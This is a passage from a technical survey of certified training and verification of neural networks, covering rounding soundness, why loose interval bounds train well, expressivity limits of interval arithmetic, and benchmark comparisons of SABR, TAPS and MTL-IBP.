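Rounding can make the verifier's bounds slightly wrong and the deployed network's output different from what exact arithmetic would give.

Outward rounding deals with the first problem. Wang and colleagues rounded their bounds outwards in ReluVal in 2018. Krukowski and colleagues later used an interval library that controls every rounding error and, despite ReluVal, described their approach as, to their knowledge, the first to do so. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, not on the GPUs used for large networks.

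The second problem led the competition to change its rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample counts as a refutation only if its input and the output computed by one fixed reference program satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on the software.

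The competition counted one error for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. These counts include programming errors and missing counterexamples, so they cannot be used to determine how often rounding was the cause. A certified margin of 0.5 leaves ample room for an ordinary network's rounding errors, but a margin of 10⁻⁶ may not. Szász and colleagues showed, by building networks to mislead verifiers, that someone who controls the weights can make even a large margin unreliable.

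## Why loose bounds train well, 2020–2026

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks than training with looser ones, even though tighter bounds let a verifier prove more about a finished network. The interval-trained networks of 2018 had already suggested this. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) studied it systematically by training the same networks with five kinds of bound and certifying each network with the bound it was trained on.

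The tightness column in the table is for an MNIST network with ordinary training. It gives the area under the curve that plots the share of certified images against the perturbation radius, so a larger number means a tighter bound. The other columns give certified accuracy after training, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10 |
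|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic intervals, as in ReluVal | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN with interval ranges | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| Parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | Out of memory |

The interval rule came first in five of six combinations of data and network. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where CROWN with interval ranges reached 41.1% and the interval rule reached 40.4%.

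Symbolic intervals are never looser than plain intervals, so they certify at least as many images on any given network. The best weights for symbolic intervals are therefore at least as good as the best weights for plain intervals. Training with symbolic intervals must have done worse because gradient descent did not find such weights. This argument does not extend to CROWN, which can be looser than plain intervals on a network trained with them.

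### Jumps in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of how the tighter bounds change as training changes the weights. One is discontinuity, meaning an arbitrarily small change in a weight can make the bound jump.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training can change only w. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and the interval rule gives exactly this value. CROWN's lower line depends on which end of the range [w − 1, w + 1] is farther from zero. If w is slightly negative, the line has slope 0 and the bound is also 1. If w is slightly positive, the line has slope 1 and the bound is w, which is close to 0. The bound therefore drops by 1 as w rises past zero. Just above zero, the gradient points towards larger w and does not reflect that a tiny decrease in w would raise the bound by almost 1.

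Bounds from symbolic intervals jump when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, symbolic intervals replace each neuron's output with [0, 1 + w], so the lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the neurons become stable, their expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

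The interval rule has no such jumps, and neither do parallel lines. Their slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u approaches zero, which are the slopes used for stable neurons.

Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps separately by deliberately loosening the interval rule. One version widened every range by a fixed amount ω at both ends. The others widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped as the weights changed, so their ranges were always at least as tight as the fixed version's. On the convolutional MNIST network with ω = 1, the fixed version reached a certified accuracy of 80.0%. The version with the fewest jumps reached 81.8%, but the one with a thousand times as many reached only 57.0%. The benefit of tighter ranges thus outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not the harm from many. With ω = 0.01, the jumps were tiny and all versions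 ended between 85% and 87%.

### Sensitivity to the weights

The other property is sensitivity. If all first-layer weights shift by a distance δ along the gradient, the output bound becomes a function of δ, and Jovanović and colleagues define sensitivity as the degree of the polynomials in that function. The interval rule only adds, multiplies by constants and cuts off at zero, so its bound is piecewise linear in δ. With parallel lines, the slope u/(u − l) is a quotient of two quantities that both depend on δ. Each further layer multiplies and adds such quotients, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows rapidly.

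For the interval rule and symbolic intervals, the sensitivity is 1. For parallel lines and CROWN, in a network with k ≥ 2 weight layers of M neurons each, it can be as high as

2 · 3^(k−2) · M^(k−1)

With five layers of 100 neurons, the worst-case limit on the degree is 5.4 billion. The real function may be far simpler, but a high degree leaves room for many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

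Only the interval rule is both continuous and insensitive. Other bounds are difficult to repair because improving one property can worsen another. For example, keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jump at w = 0 but creates a new one where a neuron becomes inactive, because the lower bound on its output changes there from l to 0. Removing that jump too makes the bound much looser. None of the modified bounds Jovanović and colleagues tried worked better for training than the interval rule.

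The two properties do not predict the whole ranking. Symbolic intervals trained the convolutional MNIST network far better than parallel lines did, but they trained the fully connected one worse. The networks had only three to five layers, because CROWN needs too much memory for larger ones.

### Smoothness of the loss

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gave a related explanation, based on measurements of the loss during training. Along the direction of each training step, the loss varied much more with two tighter bounds, Wong and Kolter's dual bound and CROWN with interval ranges, than with the interval rule. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 while ε rose to 8/255. Early on, when ε was small, the loss was 0.85 with the dual bound, 1.20 with CROWN and 1.64 with the interval rule. By the end,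 the interval rule had the lowest verified error, at 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for the dual bound and 75.82% for CROWN.

Lee and colleagues studied how much the gradient of the loss can change from one step to the next, since a gradient that changes abruptly is less reliable for choosing the next step. A linear method bounds each margin by a function â₀·x′ + d of the input x′. Their upper limit on the gradient's change has three terms, two of which depend on how quickly the coefficients â₀ change with the weights, and one of those two is also proportional to ε. The interval rule has no such coefficients, so both terms vanish.

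This fits the observation that tighter bounds mostly fail at large radii. But the derivation assumes that the gradient of the constant d changes at a limited rate, and Jovanović and colleagues point out that bounds with jumps violate its assumptions. So for CROWN with interval ranges, only the measurements support the explanation. Lee and colleagues also built a training bound that was about as tight as CROWN with interval ranges but had a smoother loss, and it lowered the verified error to 70.92%.

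### Smoothing the loss

If a rough loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should let the tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes of the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is Gaussian with standard deviation σ

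The smoothed loss provably has no jumps and has derivatives of every order, provided that the original loss L does not grow too fast. On a small convolutional network, setting the smoothing parameter σ to 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, while a value ten times larger flattened the loss until it carried almost no information.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient in two ways. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite points, θ + e and θ − e, and moves the weights towards the point with the lower loss, without differentiating the bound. The next table gives certified accuracies for a network with three weight layers and about 5,000 to 7,000 weights. All accuracies were measured with a complete verifier, so the evaluation did not penalize networks trained with loose bounds.

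| Data and radius | Interval rule, ordinary gradient | Interval rule, PGPE | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

DeepPoly with PGPE beat the interval rule with PGPE in every row, but it beat the interval rule with ordinary gradients only at the two smaller radii. The PGPE comparison may favour DeepPoly, because those runs started from networks trained on PGD attacks, for which interval bounds are very wide.

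The second method, randomized gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at a few nearby points. Two points are enough in practice, so RGS only doubles the computation, but it misses any jump in the bound. For example, CROWN's bound for the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 is 1 for negative w and w for positive w, so it jumps at w = 0. With σ = 0.1, the derivative of the smoothed bound at that point is about 0.5 − 4.0 = −3.5, where −4.0 comes from the jump. RGS averages the slopes 0 and 1 and gets 0.5, which has the wrong sign.

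RGS nevertheless worked well on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a network with 281,000 weights reached a certified accuracy of 54.91% when trained with DeepPoly and RGS, against 45.36% with the interval rule. DeepPoly with ordinary gradients had already reached 53.16%, so most of the gain came without smoothing, and the paradox of looser bounds training better hardly appeared in this setting. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 54.92% with the interval rule to 67.88% with DeepPoly and RGS. At small radii, much of the accuracy loss in interval training therefore comes from the loose bound, not from robustness itself.

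At 8/255, the interval rule still led, with 29.12% against 25.25% for DeepPoly with RGS, but starting DeepPoly from interval-trained weights raised its result to 29.25%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii leave so many neurons unstable that no verifier can handle a network without the stronger restriction of interval training.

The tighter bound also requires far more computation. Interval training of the network with 281,000 weights took about an hour on one GPU. DeepPoly with RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per pass through the data, or about 350 for the full 160 passes, and Balauca and colleagues estimate 48 GPU-hours per pass for PGPE. Seven-layer networks with 17 million weights, which are routinely trained with interval bounds, were too large to train with the tighter bound.

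### A measure of tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, asked what interval training does to the weights. For each output, they divide the width of the true range by the width that the interval rule computes:

τ = true width / interval width

A value of 1 means that the interval rule is exact, and a value near 0 means that its range is far too wide. For two linear layers and an input box of half-width ε, the first section's formulas for the two widths give

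τ = (|W₂W₁|ε) / (|W₂||W₁|ε)

with a separate division for each output.

Suppose that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that the two layers compute

h₁ = x₁ − 3x₂, h₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

y₁ = h₁ + 2h₂, y₂ = 2h₁ + h₂

Multiplying out gives y₁ = 3x₁ + 3x₂ and y₂ = 3x₁ − 3x₂, so both outputs run from −6 to 6. The interval rule gives each hidden neuron the range [−4, 4] and each output a half-width of 4 + 2·4 = 12, so τ = 6/12 = 0.5 for both outputs.

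The excess comes entirely from x₂, which reaches y₁ through h₁ with weight −3 and through h₂ with weight 6. The true effect is the sum, 3, but the interval rule adds the absolute values, giving 3 + 6 = 9. The paths from x₁ have weights 1 and 2, which have the same sign, so the rule gives the correct total of 3.

Two linear layers have exact intervals on every box if and only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have weights of opposite sign. Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary. The same outputs also result from h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, followed by y₁ = 3h₁ + 3h₂ and y₂ = 3h₁ − 3h₂. Here only one path joins each input to each output, so nothing can cancel and τ = 1. The ordinary loss is the same for both networks, but the interval loss is lower for the second.

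If no weight is zero, exact intervals restrict which functions a network can compute. Consider one hidden neuron with input weights a and b and output weights c and d. For the example's outputs, ac, bc and ad would have to be positive and bd negative. But (ac)(bd) equals (ad)(bc), and these signs would make the first negative and the second positive. No fully connected pair of layers can therefore compute these two outputs with exact intervals, however many hidden neurons it has. For n inputs and n outputs, only 2n − 1 of the n² signs in W₂W₁ are free, which is 19 out of 100 when n = 10.

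A classifier has to respond to the same input feature with different signs for different classes, and tight intervals limit the sign patterns it can use. This explains the drop in ordinary accuracy more directly than the shape of the loss function does.

### Width, depth and training

At the start of training, τ is small. For two linear layers with independent Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues computed the ratio of the average widths, which for large n is about

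τ ≈ √(π/(2n))

At n = 500, this gives 0.056. For L layers with at least n neurons in each hidden layer, the ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six layers of 500 neurons therefore start with intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. The ratio does not depend on the scale of the weights, so the initialisation of Shi and colleagues does not change it.

Mao and colleagues also proved that the interval part of the loss pushes τ upwards during training. The proof covers linear networks in which τ is the same for every input and output, and it requires the true widths to be less sensitive to the weights than the interval widths are. In 2026 they formalised all their theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The formalisation rules out gaps in the derivations but does not extend them to ReLU networks.

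For ReLU networks, they measured τ on boxes so small that no neuron switches between active and inactive, which makes the network linear inside each box. On a small MNIST network, this value was within 0.5% of the exact one for radii up to 0.05. The next table shows results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The accuracies for COLT, a certified training method that uses tighter bounds instead of intervals, come from an earlier publication.

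| Training and radius | Ordinary accuracy | τ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks, 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| COLT, 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| Interval rule, 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD attacks, 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT, 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| Interval rule, 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Interval training raised τ by two to three orders of magnitude over attack-based training. Networks with higher τ had lower ordinary accuracy. But COLT's result at 2/255 shows that a network with very low τ can have high certified accuracy if the verifier is strong enough. At 8/255, the interval-trained network had the higher certified accuracy, which agrees with Balauca and colleagues' results at that radius.

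The theory also predicts that extra depth harms interval training more than extra width, because τ falls exponentially with depth but only in proportion to 1/√n with width. In networks of 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network by up to 16 times kept raising certified training accuracy, with diminishing returns. On test images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy only from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

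### What interval-certifiable networks can express

The restriction on signs applies to two linear layers, and ReLU networks are less restricted. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that interval bounds do not rule out accurate networks. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates f and has lower and upper interval bounds within δ of f's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region.

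Suppose a classification task has two classes of images, and no ball around an image of the first class touches a ball around an image of the second. A continuous function can then equal 1 on every ball of the first class and −1 on every ball of the second. With δ = 1/2, the theorem gives a network whose interval output is at least 1/2 on the first class and at most −1/2 on the second, so the interval rule certifies every image. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to many other activation functions. Neither result shows that a network of practical size is enough or that gradient descent can find it.

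Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved two negative results in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. One concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes. If there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval arithmetic cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on intervals of radius α around all of them, however many neurons the network has. For α = 1/2, this rules out nine or more points.

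A step from 0 to 1 shows why a second hidden layer helps. With one hidden layer, the step can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). For x between 2 and 5, the output is always 1, but the interval rule gives [2, 5] − [1, 4] = [−2, 4]. With two hidden layers, the same step is 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). The inner ReLU has the range [2, 5], so the outer one receives [−4, −1] and returns exactly 0, which removes the excess width before the final subtraction. The interval rule therefore gives the correct output of 1.

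The other negative result applies to ReLU networks of any depth and needs only three points. The points are −2, 0 and 2, with alternating classes, and a single network must have a proof for every closed interval inside (−3, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 3). Neighbouring regions touch at −1 and 1, so a continuous output has to pass through zero there. The margin may therefore be tiny on [−0.99, 0.99] and even smaller on [−0.999, 0.999]. Mirman and colleagues proved that no single network works for all such intervals. This does not contradict the 2019 theorem, which provides a network with a small enough δ for each interval separately.

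They use this result to explain the gap between certified accuracies of about 60% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary accuracies above 95%. The explanation is incomplete because a benchmark tests one fixed radius. As long as the balls of different classes stay apart at that radius, the approximation theorem applies and the impossibility theorem does not.

### Exact bounds beyond intervals

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions a ReLU network can compute in a way that lets a given relaxation find the exact output range on every box. It covers functions made of finitely many linear pieces. With one input, the interval rule can be exact for every such function that only rises or only falls, because a network can build the function from steps that all go in the same direction. An earlier theorem shows that no network makes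 the rule exact for |x| on every box. For example, writing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives [0, 2] on the box [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1].

DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can be exact for |x| and every other convex function of one input. With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on max(x, y). The usual network for it computes y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line gives

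y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network avoids the problem on all boxes. Yet max(x, y) never falls when either input rises, so two evaluations at opposite corners of the box would give its exact range.

| Relaxation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | Error below a fixed tolerance on every box | Possible for every continuous function |
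| Interval rule, one hidden layer | Proof at radius α around points 2 apart | Impossible for 2/α + 5 alternating points |
| Interval rule | Proof on every closed interval inside touching regions | Impossible for three points |
| Triangle relaxation | Exact range on every box | Possible for convex functions of one input, impossible for max(x, y) |

The approximation theorem also covers max(x, y), since it permits an error of δ, so a network need not lose accuracy just because exact bounds are impossible. But the approximating networks may be much larger than those that people train, and for a fixed architecture, a tighter relaxation can give precise bounds for more functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues expected tighter relaxations to yield better networks once someone solved the optimisation problems, and the results with DeepPoly at small radii support this.

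Multi-neuron relaxations avoid the limits of the triangle relaxation by enclosing several ReLUs of a layer in one convex set. With a single input and a single hidden layer, they can be exact for every piecewise linear function. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that, if no layer has more than k neurons, a relaxation that takes k neurons together is as precise as any that works layer by layer. PGPE could train on such bounds because it needs no gradients. So far, Balauca and colleagues have used it with α-CROWN on an MNIST network of 1,100 weights. Certified accuracy at radius 0.1 was 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly.

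## Certified training beyond the full interval, 2022–2026

Interval training makes networks easy to certify, but it restricts the weights and so lowers accuracy. By 2022, complete verifiers could certify networks with much looser intervals, so training no longer needed such a strong restriction. The training loss also did not have to be a guaranteed bound, because the verifier produces the proof after training and the proof's validity does not depend on the loss. The loss only has to produce an accurate network that the verifier can certify.

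Newer methods therefore replace the upper bound on the worst-case loss with an estimate. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the loss at one permitted input cannot exceed the maximum over all of them, while interval bounds give an upper bound. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP combine attacks and interval bounds in different ways, each with a parameter that moves the loss from one towards the other. COLT combined attacks with bounds earlier, but it did worse than plain interval training at large radii.

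In the formulas below, L_adv is the cross-entropy loss at the input x_adv that an attack has found. L_IBP(x, ε) is the same loss computed from the interval bounds on the margins over the box of radius ε around x.

### SABR: a small box around an adversarial example

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, propagate intervals for only a small part of the permitted ball. Their method, SABR, has three steps:

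1. A PGD attack searches the ball of radius ε around x for the input x_adv with the highest loss.
2. SABR moves x_adv inwards, if necessary, to a point x′ such that the box of radius λε around x′ fits inside the ball.
3. The interval rule bounds the margins over this small box.

The loss is

L_SABR = L_IBP(x′, λε)

With λ = 0, the box shrinks to the adversarial example and the loss is L_adv. With λ = 1, the box fills the whole ball, so x′ = x and the loss is that of plain interval training.

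The one-input network from the earlier sections shows how SABR's bound changes with λ. Its input lies in [−1, 1], and its margin h₂ − h₁ + 1.5 has a true minimum of 1.17 at x = −1/3. If the attack finds this point, SABR's bound on the margin is 0.97 for λ = 0.1, 0.17 for λ = 0.5 and −1.5 for λ = 1. But below x = −1/2 both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts at x = −1 stays there. With λ = 0.1, the small box then covers [−1, −0.8], where the margin is 1.5. The loss therefore understates the worst case, since 1.5 is above the true minimum.

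Shrinking the box reduces the excess width more than proportionally, because ReLUs, unlike weighted sums, do not scale width by a constant factor. For a pre-activation interval centred on −1, doubling the half-width from 2 to 4 changes the interval from [−3, 1] to [−5, 3], but the ReLU's output interval triples in width, from [0, 1] to [0, 3]. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever a negative centre is more likely than the positive centre of the same size. Trained networks tend to meet this condition because they have more inactive than active neurons.

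SABR-trained networks fall between interval-trained and PGD-trained ones in their shares of unstable and active neurons. Müller and colleagues used the interval rule to identify unstable neurons on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. On average, 1.2% of neurons were unstable after interval training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after PGD training. On unperturbed images, 26% were active after interval training, 36% after SABR and 37% after PGD training. SABR therefore recovered most of the activity lost in interval training while leaving few neurons for the verifier to split.

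The choice of verifier matters much more for such networks. Müller and colleagues trained networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and certified each with the interval rule, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. MN-BaB is a complete verifier that combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations. At λ = 1, the three verifiers gave similar certified accuracies. As λ fell, the share of images that the interval rule could certify dropped quickly. The share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when λ became too small.

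### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, divide the network instead of the ball. Their method, TAPS, propagates intervals through the first layers, which gives a box [l, u] of possible values at the split. It then runs a PGD attack inside this box against the remaining layers, separately for each rival class j:

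L_TAPS = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the lowest margin over class j found in [l, u]

The estimate can be too high because the box contains values that no real input produces, but the attack may also miss the worst point of the box, which lowers the estimate and partly cancels the first error. More importantly, the attack evaluates the later layers exactly at each point it tries, so they add no excess width.

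The network of repeated blocks from the section on certified radii shows the effect. Each block returns its input unchanged, but the interval rule triples the interval's width. Let the input lie in [0.9, 1.1] and let the margin be 1.5 minus the output of the second block. The true minimum margin is 0.4, but the interval rule gives −0.4. If TAPS splits the network between the blocks, the first block's interval is [0.7, 1.3], and a successful attack on the second block finds a margin of 0.2.

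The parameter in TAPS is where the network is split. If no layers come before the split, the attack runs on the input ball, and TAPS becomes attack-based training with one attack per rival class. If only the last weighted sum comes after the split, an attack that finds the minimum gives the interval bound, because intervals are exact for a single weighted sum over a box.

Training must also pass a gradient from the attacked point back to the ends of the box, although no differentiable formula connects them. TAPS uses a substitute rule for each coordinate. The lower end receives the full gradient when the point is there, and its share falls linearly to zero as the point moves to the middle of the interval. Beyond the middle, the upper end's share rises linearly from zero to the full gradient.

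The final training loss is the product of L_TAPS and L_IBP. By the product rule, each factor weights the other's gradient, so the TAPS gradient gets more weight on examples with a high interval loss. A variant, STAPS, applies the same split to SABR's small box. On a small network, Mao and colleagues found that SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of the interval rule's, and that TAPS reduced it by another factor of five.

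### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP: one coefficient

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, obtained similar results by simply averaging. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, MTL-IBP averages the two losses, and Exp-IBP averages their logarithms:

CC-IBP: cross-entropy loss of the margins (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

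Exp-IBP: L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α

Here m_adv contains the margins at the adversarial example, and m_IBP contains their interval lower bounds over the full ball. All three losses equal the attack loss at α = 0 and the interval loss at α = 1. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as α grows, and they show that SABR is also expressive, with λ in the role of α.

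For the one-input network, the attack margin is 1.17 and the interval bound is −1.5. With a single rival class, the attack loss is 0.27 and the interval loss is 1.70. At α = 1/2, the combined loss is 0.68 for Exp-IBP, 0.78 for CC-IBP and 0.99 for MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP loss is never below the other two at the same α, so the same α puts more weight on the interval bounds in MTL-IBP.

According to De Palma and colleagues, Fan and Li had already used averaging equivalent to MTL-IBP as a baseline in 2021, but only with α = 1/2 and in a training scheme that treats the layers one after another. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval rule certified 26.22% of the images for the baseline network and 34.61% for an MTL-IBP network with the same α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the training scheme and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties.

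They also tested the assumption behind SABR and TAPS that a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss gives a better network. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with five values of α at each radius and held back a fifth of the training images for evaluation. Since the exact worst-case loss takes too long to compute, they used a branch-and-bound upper bound on it, with a limit of 15 seconds per margin. They judged networks by the sum of the ordinary loss and the branch-and-bound loss, where lower is better. At 2/255, the best networks came from training losses above the branch-and-bound value, and at 8/255 from losses below it. The most precise estimate did not give the best network at either radius, so the best α has to be found by trial.

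### Results with a common verifier

Early comparisons of these methods used networks trained on different schedules and certified with different verifiers and time limits. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) therefore reimplemented the methods in one library, tuned them all systematically and certified every network with MN-BaB. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The last three rows are De Palma and colleagues' own results with OVAL, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses β-CROWN's bounds. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

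| Method | Verifier | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | MN-BaB | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 | – |
| CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 | – |
| SABR | MN-BaB | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 | – |
| TAPS | MN-BaB | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 | – |
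| STAPS | MN-BaB | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 | – |
| MTL-IBP | MN-BaB | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | – |
| MTL-IBP | OVAL | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 20.15 / 12.13 |
| CC-IBP | OVAL | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 19.62 / 11.87 |
| Exp-IBP | OVAL | 80.61 / 61.65 | 53.97 / 35.04 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 22.73 / 13.30 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP improved on plain interval training by 11 percentage points in standard accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gained almost 6 points in standard accuracy but only 0.13 in certified accuracy (13 of the 10,000 test images). TAPS estimated the worst-case loss more precisely than SABR on the small network but certified fewer images at 2/255, which fits De Palma and colleagues' finding about precision.

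### Why small radii gain more

At a small radius, fewer neurons are unstable, so branch and bound can certify a network even if training did little to tighten its intervals. Training can then rely mostly on the attack loss. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01. At 8/255, branch and bound is less effective, and the best α was around 0.5. The interval loss is usually much larger than the attack loss, so at this weight it restricts the network nearly as much as training with plain intervals does.

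Plain interval training also leaves less room for improvement at the larger radius. In CTBench, the best networks of the same architecture trained only on attacks withstood attacks on 72.42% of the test images at 2/255 and 42.48% at 8/255. Plain interval training certifies 55.99% and 35.28%, which are 16 and 7 points lower. Certified accuracy can exceed the accuracy of attack-trained networks under attack, but it rarely does.

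### Which advances survived equal tuning

Before comparing the methods, Mao and colleagues corrected two faults in published programs. Both concern the mean and variance that batch normalisation computes for each batch. When a batch was too large for memory, some programs processed it in parts and normalised each part with its own statistics. Other programs ran the attack with long-term averages of the statistics but computed the ordinary loss with those of the current batch, so the attack and the ordinary loss used slightly different networks. CTBench computes the statistics once per full batch and uses them throughout. Mao and colleagues also strengthened the penalty on large weights until accuracy on training and validation images roughly matched, because the published settings often overfitted.

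The next table shows how this changed the lead, in percentage points of certified accuracy, of the best newer method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) over plain interval training.

| Data and radius | Lead in the original publications | Lead in CTBench |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

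Once interval training received the same care, the newer methods still did better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but most of their small lead at the larger radii disappeared. The TinyImageNet result depends on MTL-IBP, since CROWN-IBP from 2019 certified more images than SABR or TAPS.

Not all of CTBench's higher certified accuracies came from better training. At 2/255, every method except plain interval training had lower standard accuracy than in its original publication. MTL-IBP, for example, gained 1.2 points in certified accuracy but lost 1.3 in standard accuracy. One pair of accuracies is not enough to tell whether such a network is better or only makes a different tradeoff between the two.

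### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, had already compared curves instead of single points. Their method, ACERT, gives every training image its own radius, the largest one at which the interval rule currently certifies it, up to a fixed limit. The loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · L_IBP(x, ε(x))

where ε(x) is the image's own radius. An image that the network misclassifies has radius zero, so it contributes only its ordinary loss. Finding each radius takes two to four steps of a root-finding algorithm. Varying κ then traces a curve. On CIFAR-10 at a standard accuracy of 75%, ACERT's average certified radius was 18% of the limit, against 9% for interval training. Nurlanov and colleagues used only the interval rule for certification, so their results do not show how ACERT compares with SABR or MTL-IBP under a strong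 verifier.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (June 2026), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos applied the same principle to interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. They looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats in one accuracy without being worse in the other. An automatic search chose all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the radius used in training. They ran three searches of 100 configurations each for every method and benchmark. Incomplete verifiers guided the search, and the complete verifier α,β-CROWN then certified the most promising networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

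On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks were on the combined front. SABR generally had the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. Better settings alone raised both of SABR's accuracies on CIFAR-10 by more than one point over its best earlier result, and both of MTL-IBP's on TinyImageNet by about two points. The original publications therefore understated the progress at small radii.

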